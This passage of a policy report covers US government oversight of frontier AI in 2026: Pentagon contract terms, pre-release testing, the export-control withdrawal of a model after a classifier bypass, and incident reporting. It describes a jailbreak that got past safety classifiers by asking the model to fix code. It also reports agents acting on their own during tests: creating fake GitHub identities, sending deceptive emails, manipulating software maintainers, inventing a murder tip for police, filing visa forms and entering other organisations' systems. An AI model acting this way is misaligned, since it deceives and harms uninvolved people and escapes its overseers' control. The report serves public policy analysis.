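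Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits. Warren strongly opposes the administration, but her questions are fair, and without the answers outsiders can't tell whether the companies negotiated separate terms or all accepted the same ones.

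Congress may now find it harder to get such answers from the companies. An executive order of 20 November requires all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer that wanted to show Congress how its limits worked might therefore need the customer's permission.

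### The June memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, replacing a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security users of AI. Four provisions in the full text (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026) matter most to developers.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether approval permits everything on that list or only modification. If it permits only modification, a vendor can never be allowed the power to block a use, even with the government's permission. The White House took the more lenient view in its fact sheet, *President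 Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, where prior approval also applies to disabling and degrading.

The difference matters to OpenAI because a classifier that rejects a request prevents a use, and OpenAI said publicly in February that it kept full discretion over its classifiers. On the lenient reading, the Pentagon could approve the classifiers beforehand, and may already have done so by signing the contract. OpenAI would still need approval for any later update that materially changed the system. On the strict reading, OpenAI would have to give up the control it presents as its best safeguard.

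Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, including work they do as subcontractors. An agency can declare the company in default, or it can end the contract for its own convenience without showing that the company broke it. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year for reasons such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

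Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower, because section 2 concerns a vendor's ability to interfere with a system and does not expressly ban written limits on use. But "pattern of conduct" is vague, and the memorandum came only three months after the quarrel with Anthropic. A cautious company would probably assume that agencies will read it as broadly as the law firm does.

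The other two provisions give developers some reasons to cooperate. Section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors, though it does not guarantee that every operation will have a spare model. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the NSA the same 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect frontier AI. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence, vetting staff, joint exercises and research, and better security for data centres. They could also help against malicious distillation, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

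Gekker and colleagues thought developers would need this kind of help against the most capable states. No such partnerships seem to have been publicly announced by 3 October. They may exist anyway, since agencies have good reasons not to reveal which companies they are protecting and the memorandum does not require them to publish anything. If the agencies missed the deadline, a company could do nothing about it, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government.

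Trump had also given the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the policy cited in OpenAI's contract. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether that was long enough to analyse the risks, which include friendly fire and deliberate manipulation by adversaries. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive. Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare at the end of September, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), but no new version of the directive appears to have been published by the autumn. Until one is, OpenAI and the Pentagon do not have to establish whether they agree on which version binds them.

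### The case for the memorandum, and EPIC's objection

The administration argues that a soldier who depends on an AI system needs to know that a company cannot switch it off, and it blames the Biden policy for leaving the armed forces dependent on single vendors. In its view, commanders are accountable to the public through the elected president and remain responsible for obeying the law. The White House also thinks that security agencies have adopted AI too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

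The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that Trump removed protections without replacing them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that a framework published with the Biden memorandum banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum only requires AI use to be consistent with rights and privacy law, and gives little guidance on how to achieve this. EPIC also objects to the new memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because the law protects many noncitizens too.

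EPIC is right about the loss of detail, though Trump ordered officials to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days. The objection about citizens is weaker, because the memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" without limiting the ban to citizens, and it could not remove anyone's constitutional rights. OpenAI's contract is clearer on this point because it protects US persons.

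Two former officials view the memorandum more favourably. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy under Biden, sees more continuity than change and approves of holding commanders responsible, though he questions whether people will trust this White House to apply the rules. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum gives the government control of deployed systems but leaves open who decides the limits of their lawful use. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, both want Congress involved. Nguyen wants it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. This would also help with hold-up, because neither a defense secretary nor a developer could drop the limit when it became inconvenient.

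### Negotiated terms, or the buyer's terms?

OpenAI negotiated successfully to keep its models in the cloud and have its own staff cleared to work with them, and it obtained new language on surveillance within days of signing. But the lawful-use rule came from Hegseth's January memo, and all eight companies in the May announcement accepted a version of it. The Pentagon therefore decided the scope of use, while OpenAI had some influence over wording and delivery. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the other seven companies had similar influence.

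Government buyers commonly set terms, and developers can decide whether the business is worth accepting them. In September, for example, the Pentagon began requiring AI coding services to guarantee that they would not train outside models on its data, and to let officials audit their use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The terms on control differ because Trump changed the government's policy after OpenAI had signed, and backed the change with a threat to end contracts. This looks like an attempt to renegotiate a signed contract, unless the Pentagon treats the existing classifiers as already approved.

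The public terms also include very little about emergencies. OpenAI's statement implies that if a classifier blocked a lawful request during an operation, OpenAI would decide whether to change the classifier. The memorandum implies that OpenAI should not be able to block such a request without approval. Neither document names the person a commander should call. OpenAI expected the Pentagon to set up a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and military officials, which could discuss such cases in advance. But OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue and did not mention any power to settle disputes.

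The airlines' contracts also specify how many aircraft they must supply, how quickly and at what rate. Nothing published shows whether AI developers would have to put the military ahead of their commercial customers if a war suddenly multiplied its demand for AI, or who would pay. The memorandum calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help in national security work. Crowell & Moring points out that the memorandum does not explain how the government would call on these experts, and that joining the reserve could become an unofficial condition of getting contracts.

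Neither OpenAI's published clauses nor the memorandum sets out how a developer would leave. OpenAI can terminate if the Pentagon breaks the agreement, and agencies can terminate if a company's conduct displeases them. The Pentagon took months to replace Claude, during a war and with Anthropic's help. A waiver could let an agency keep buying for up to a year while it finds another supplier, but it would not oblige the developer to keep selling.

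## Government testing of AI models before release, and the withdrawal of June 2026

Unlike the Pentagon's contracts, which cover models its staff already use, testing agreements cover models before the public can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements with the US government in 2024, and three more companies followed in May 2026. The Commerce Department, which runs the testing office, also imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve the matter. They had agreed on how the government would examine a model, but apparently not on what to do if officials thought a released model was too dangerous.

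### What developers hand over

The first two agreements date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI and Microsoft will also develop shared datasets and procedures for testing the company's models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

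CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that adopted the Data Encryption Standard with the NSA's help. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. If an ordinary version refused to write code for a cyberattack, evaluators would learn that its safeguards had worked, but not how much the model could help an attacker who got past them. Testing both versions lets evaluators assess the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards separately.

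Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons scientist can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets.

NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Readers cannot tell from the total how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

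### A larger institute in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with more resources. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls the American office "a bit player" in current debates and the British one "far larger and more powerful". The two appear to have similar access to models, at least for some developers. Microsoft has an agreement with each, and Anthropic had the US government and the British institute test the safeguards on one of its June models before releasing it.

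In the summer of 2026, the British institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute was partly responsible because it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

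In its disclosure, the British institute named the models, admitted its own part, and alerted other evaluators to a risk of testing models without safeguards. The models had tried to deceive people who had not agreed to take part in any test. NIST's May announcement, by contrast, gave the number of CAISI's evaluations but none of the results. Still, one disclosure doesn't prove that the British institute publishes everything it finds.

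### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos was too good at hacking for a public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to a limited group of organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar, which Anthropic thought might happen in six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

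Anthropic briefed senior US officials about Mythos, but nobody had required it to limit the release. This worried officials because another developer with a similar model might be less careful. The White House began considering a formal review of new models.

### The executive order of 2 June

In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch the president sign an order on testing AI models before release, then abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump signed the order on 2 June. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR.

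The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give agencies access to it, and work with them to select "trusted partners" for early access.

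| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director designates covered models; the agency helps design the tests and the framework |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the framework; leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps design the tests and the framework; advises on designations; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
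| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the tests, the framework and designations |

In May, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. But the order gives the Commerce Department only an advisory role, and the NSA's director does not have to consult the department about which models are covered.

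The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, not when it plans a public release. For example, if partners are due to receive a model on 1 September, agencies could have it from 2 August, and the public might wait much longer. This timing suits a cautious release such as Project Glasswing but is harder to apply to a model that goes straight to the public.

The order does not specify what should happen if agencies find a problem during those 30 days. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. This clause did not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used one of those powers to require a licence.

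Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overlooks CAISI's work. The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so it did not exist when Anthropic released its next models.

### The flaw in Fable 5

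On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The company said that it, the US government, the British institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

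Anthropic deliberately set Fable's safety classifiers to block many requests that looked like hacking but were probably harmless. A user who partly bypassed the classifiers would then get through only these requests, not dangerous ones. The disadvantage was that Fable would also refuse some ordinary programming work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of the Amazon report.

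Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, a small and older Claude model. If so, the government's order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and CAISI's later tests were of Fable's safeguards, so this comparison depends on the company's word.

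### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it was an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check published rules to find out whether a product needs a licence, but the department can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first changing the rules for everyone else. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on new technologies important to national security.

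Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter covered exports to any destination and access by any "foreign person", wherever located. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately.

The legal theory was new. The Harvard essay raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and gets an answer. The model stays on the company's computers, and the user receives only text. The government could reply that the user still benefits from the ability the government wants to control. Anthropic complied, and the dispute ended before a court had to decide the question.

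Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop almost all new releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

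The government did not initially explain its reasons in public, but it could have made a reasonable case. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. Officials who learned of one way past them could not know immediately whether there were worse ones. A withdrawal could be reversed later, unlike an attack that the model had helped someone carry out.

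This argument supports acting quickly, but it does not explain why officials gave so little information to Anthropic, which was well placed to check whether the flaw was serious. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. An 18 June congressional letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), called the licence requirement a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for other AI developers.

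### How the models came back

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreigners' access; Anthropic switches both models off |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
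| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. His letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Controls on Fable stayed in place for another four days. Mythos was the more dangerous model, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could use Fable.

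Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The change also caused more false alarms during programmers' ordinary work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the government's first response looks excessive, and the new classifier may have mattered partly because it gave officials a reason to lift the controls.

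Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. He announced this approval of a commercial model less than a month after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing.

Anthropic made four commitments when the models returned. It would give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common standard for the industry. The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded. This could be a case of hold-up, since Anthropic was negotiating while its newest product was off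 the market. But there is no public evidence that officials demanded the commitments, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want officials to understand its safeguards better.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the order as part of an "ad hoc" system and mentions that OpenAI had called the government's reviews of its own model unsustainable. The withdrawal was therefore probably not just a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises business customers to plan for models that could suddenly become unavailable, perhaps by using open models that they could own.

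### When is a jailbreak serious enough?

The two sides had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding justified a withdrawal. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have since begun drafting a scale with four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly |
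| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of targets | Works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs skill and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Its scores on the other two are less clear. Asking a model to fix flaws in code does not sound difficult, and Anthropic had described the approach in a public statement. The current proposal does not explain how to combine the scores. If a technique is easy but produces a result that other models can match, somebody still has to decide whether the lack of new danger outweighs the ease.

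The scale would still have given the two sides a score to debate on the first evening. It could also become an activation trigger if the government agreed in advance to seek a withdrawal only above a certain score. So far it is a proposal by companies whose own products would be scored, and they have an interest in setting that threshold high.

### Did the testing agreements help?

The government seems to have bypassed the agreements on 12 June. CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact, and Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing Fable. Yet Anthropic received a letter without details and called the order "a misunderstanding". Lutnick may have consulted CAISI privately, since both CAISI and the export control bureau answer to him, and Kessler's testimony about other agencies does not rule this out. Even if Lutnick did, the consultation did not extend to Anthropic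 in time to prevent the withdrawal.

The agreements were more useful afterwards. Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department on the next working day, and CAISI could compare the old and new safeguards. The company says it could build on nearly two years of testing with the government. Officials who had never examined a Claude model would probably have needed longer to check the repair.

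The testing agreements probably shortened the emergency by supplying testers both sides could accept, but the public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic. It is also hard to say how much time the agreements saved. Anthropic had been talking to the White House, the Treasury and security agencies for weeks about the executive order, so it would have had people to call without a testing agreement. Its size and the number of customers affected would have got it a meeting anyway.

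It also helped that CAISI could test the point in dispute by trying Amazon's technique on the new classifier and seeing whether it worked. Testing could not settle the disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance. In the Fable case, both sides also wanted the model back on the market once officials were satisfied that it was safe.

### The August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had settled the details of tests for hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 4 August Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others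 discussed the framework at the White House, and those present agreed to it.

Nolan pieced together some of the contents from other reports and from people familiar with the discussions.

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, although one source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, as close to its finished form as possible.
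- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of access, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.

A developer may already be using a dangerous model internally when it is tested before release. Limiting employees' access would address this weakness, but it could leave engineers without their newest model for several weeks.

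The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, whereas Anthropic switched Fable off in an evening. The White House may have thought that a voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models, but American companies release such models too. Smaller companies disagree about whether the exclusion helps them, by sparing them the review, or hurts them, because customers may prefer models the government has checked.

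Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Two days later, Tucker wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, even though many of its details were confidential. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

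### The NSA wants "all the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models". Under the arrangements listed in ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the NSA might use a model on the developer's computers, run it in a government facility, or use it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba would not say which companies were involved, whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the voluntary scheme was fully running.

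He was talking about buying and using AI as well as testing it. In May, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had set up a task force to put commercial models on highly classified networks. Most of its technical expertise came from the NSA's AI Security Center. There are good reasons to combine testing AI with buying and using it, because people who use a model every day learn how it fails, and the NSA knows more than CAISI about foreign hackers.

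But the combination gives the NSA a conflict of interest like the one it had over encryption. If a new model finds a weakness in widely used software, the agency may want to tell the software's maker, or to keep quiet and use the weakness against a foreign government. A developer that submits a model for a safety review might also be letting the NSA try it out as a hacking tool for free. The order allows for limits on how agencies use the models they receive. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises companies to examine those limits and the protection for their trade secrets before taking part.

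CAISI has kept a role alongside the NSA. In October it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during AI training and testing. By then its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Should the rules be public?

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A test of hacking ability may use real vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to do misleadingly well or badly on them. Foreign governments might also infer from an exact threshold which abilities worry the NSA most. Companies may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if competitors will not learn what the testers found.

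The critics disagree about how much regulation they want, but they all object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable rules, said that the rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, wants an agency that people can see and question. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's important outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

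The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the test questions, the exact thresholds and the companies' technical information. They are much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the list of offices that take part, the time limits, and the steps that follow a bad result. Publishing these would tell an attacker very little, but smaller developers need them to plan a release, and Congress needs them to judge whether the scheme is still voluntary.

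The long distrust that followed the Data Encryption Standard is a useful warning, because the government had published that method and hidden only some of the reasons behind it. With the August framework, the government has hidden the method as well.

Public rules would also have helped Anthropic in June. If the company had known which kinds of flaw could lead to a withdrawal and what evidence officials had to provide, it could have started the right repair that Friday evening. Anthropic and the Commerce Department might still have disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was serious enough.

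## Reporting of AI incidents and the Super Intelligence Force, July–December 2026

Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5, and the government acted on it within days. From July 2026, developers had to report failures by their own models. During training and testing, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, often using the internet) had got into other organisations' systems or sent them false information. Anthropic had promised when Fable returned to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, but a jailbreak is something a user does to a model. Developers and governments do not seem to have agreed whom developers should contact, or how soon, when a model misbehaved on its own.

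### Who told whom

Some of the dates here are only outer limits, because the earliest firm evidence that anyone knew is a public announcement.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected body knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents and an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |
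| OpenAI's agents and US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| Anthropic's agent and a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Anthropic's agents and the State Department's visa form | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, the date given in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so the US government knew by then at the latest.

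The announcement also warned OpenAI's competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that it prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

The Australian government learned on 10 September that in June OpenAI's agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had found out in August, between ten days and almost six weeks earlier.

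Some of the information about the US government websites came from outsiders. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report, says that OpenAI disclosed unexpected contact with sites including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. But Transluce, an independent AI research lab, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

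Anthropic told the State Department directly on 8 October that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The next day it told a new White House task force and published its own report. The department had not processed any of the applications because they were all incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

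Sources disagree about when the model submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article, dates them to August 2025 and the last one to May 2026. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. If PJ Media is right, more than a year passed before Anthropic found most of them.

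### Finding an incident takes longer than reporting it

A Claude model invented a witness's tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. The police later called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to find the tip and tell them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. By the police's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days, while searching the records sooner could have shortened it far more.

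Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for some of the delay, because it had begun by looking for the most serious cases in its cybersecurity tests and only later widened the search to milder ones. SecurityWeek reported that the first search missed a batch of records, including those of an intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. METR's request led to the discovery, though Anthropic might eventually have found the batch anyway.

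The recipients were unlikely to discover these cases themselves. A spam filter caught the murder tip before any detective saw it, and the visa forms probably looked like ones people had abandoned halfway through. Officials therefore depended on Anthropic to search its records and tell them. Both cases did little harm, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a developer would report something that could cost it a lot of money.

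Governments sometimes have to report failures to companies too. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions during the British AI Security Institute's tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

### The accord of 29 September

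Several of these incidents were already public when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for four layers of control.

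1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

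The batch of records that Anthropic missed shows how the layers might work together. A monitoring system should flag any test in which a model reaches the internet unexpectedly. The internal team would check that the system covers every batch of records, and the auditor would check the team's work. If either found a gap, the board committee would ask the managers when they would close it.

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident. The reports go to the company's directors. A company could therefore follow the accord without informing the Philadelphia police.

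The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The firm notes that President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023, and that several states have since moved towards compulsory reporting of critical incidents. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles.

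Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both supply AI services for the Pentagon's classified networks. The accord addresses any company "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring doubts whether the many businesses that only deploy them will follow it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings carry some legal risk, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

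### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

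The Force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose staff test AI models, or from the federal cybersecurity agency.

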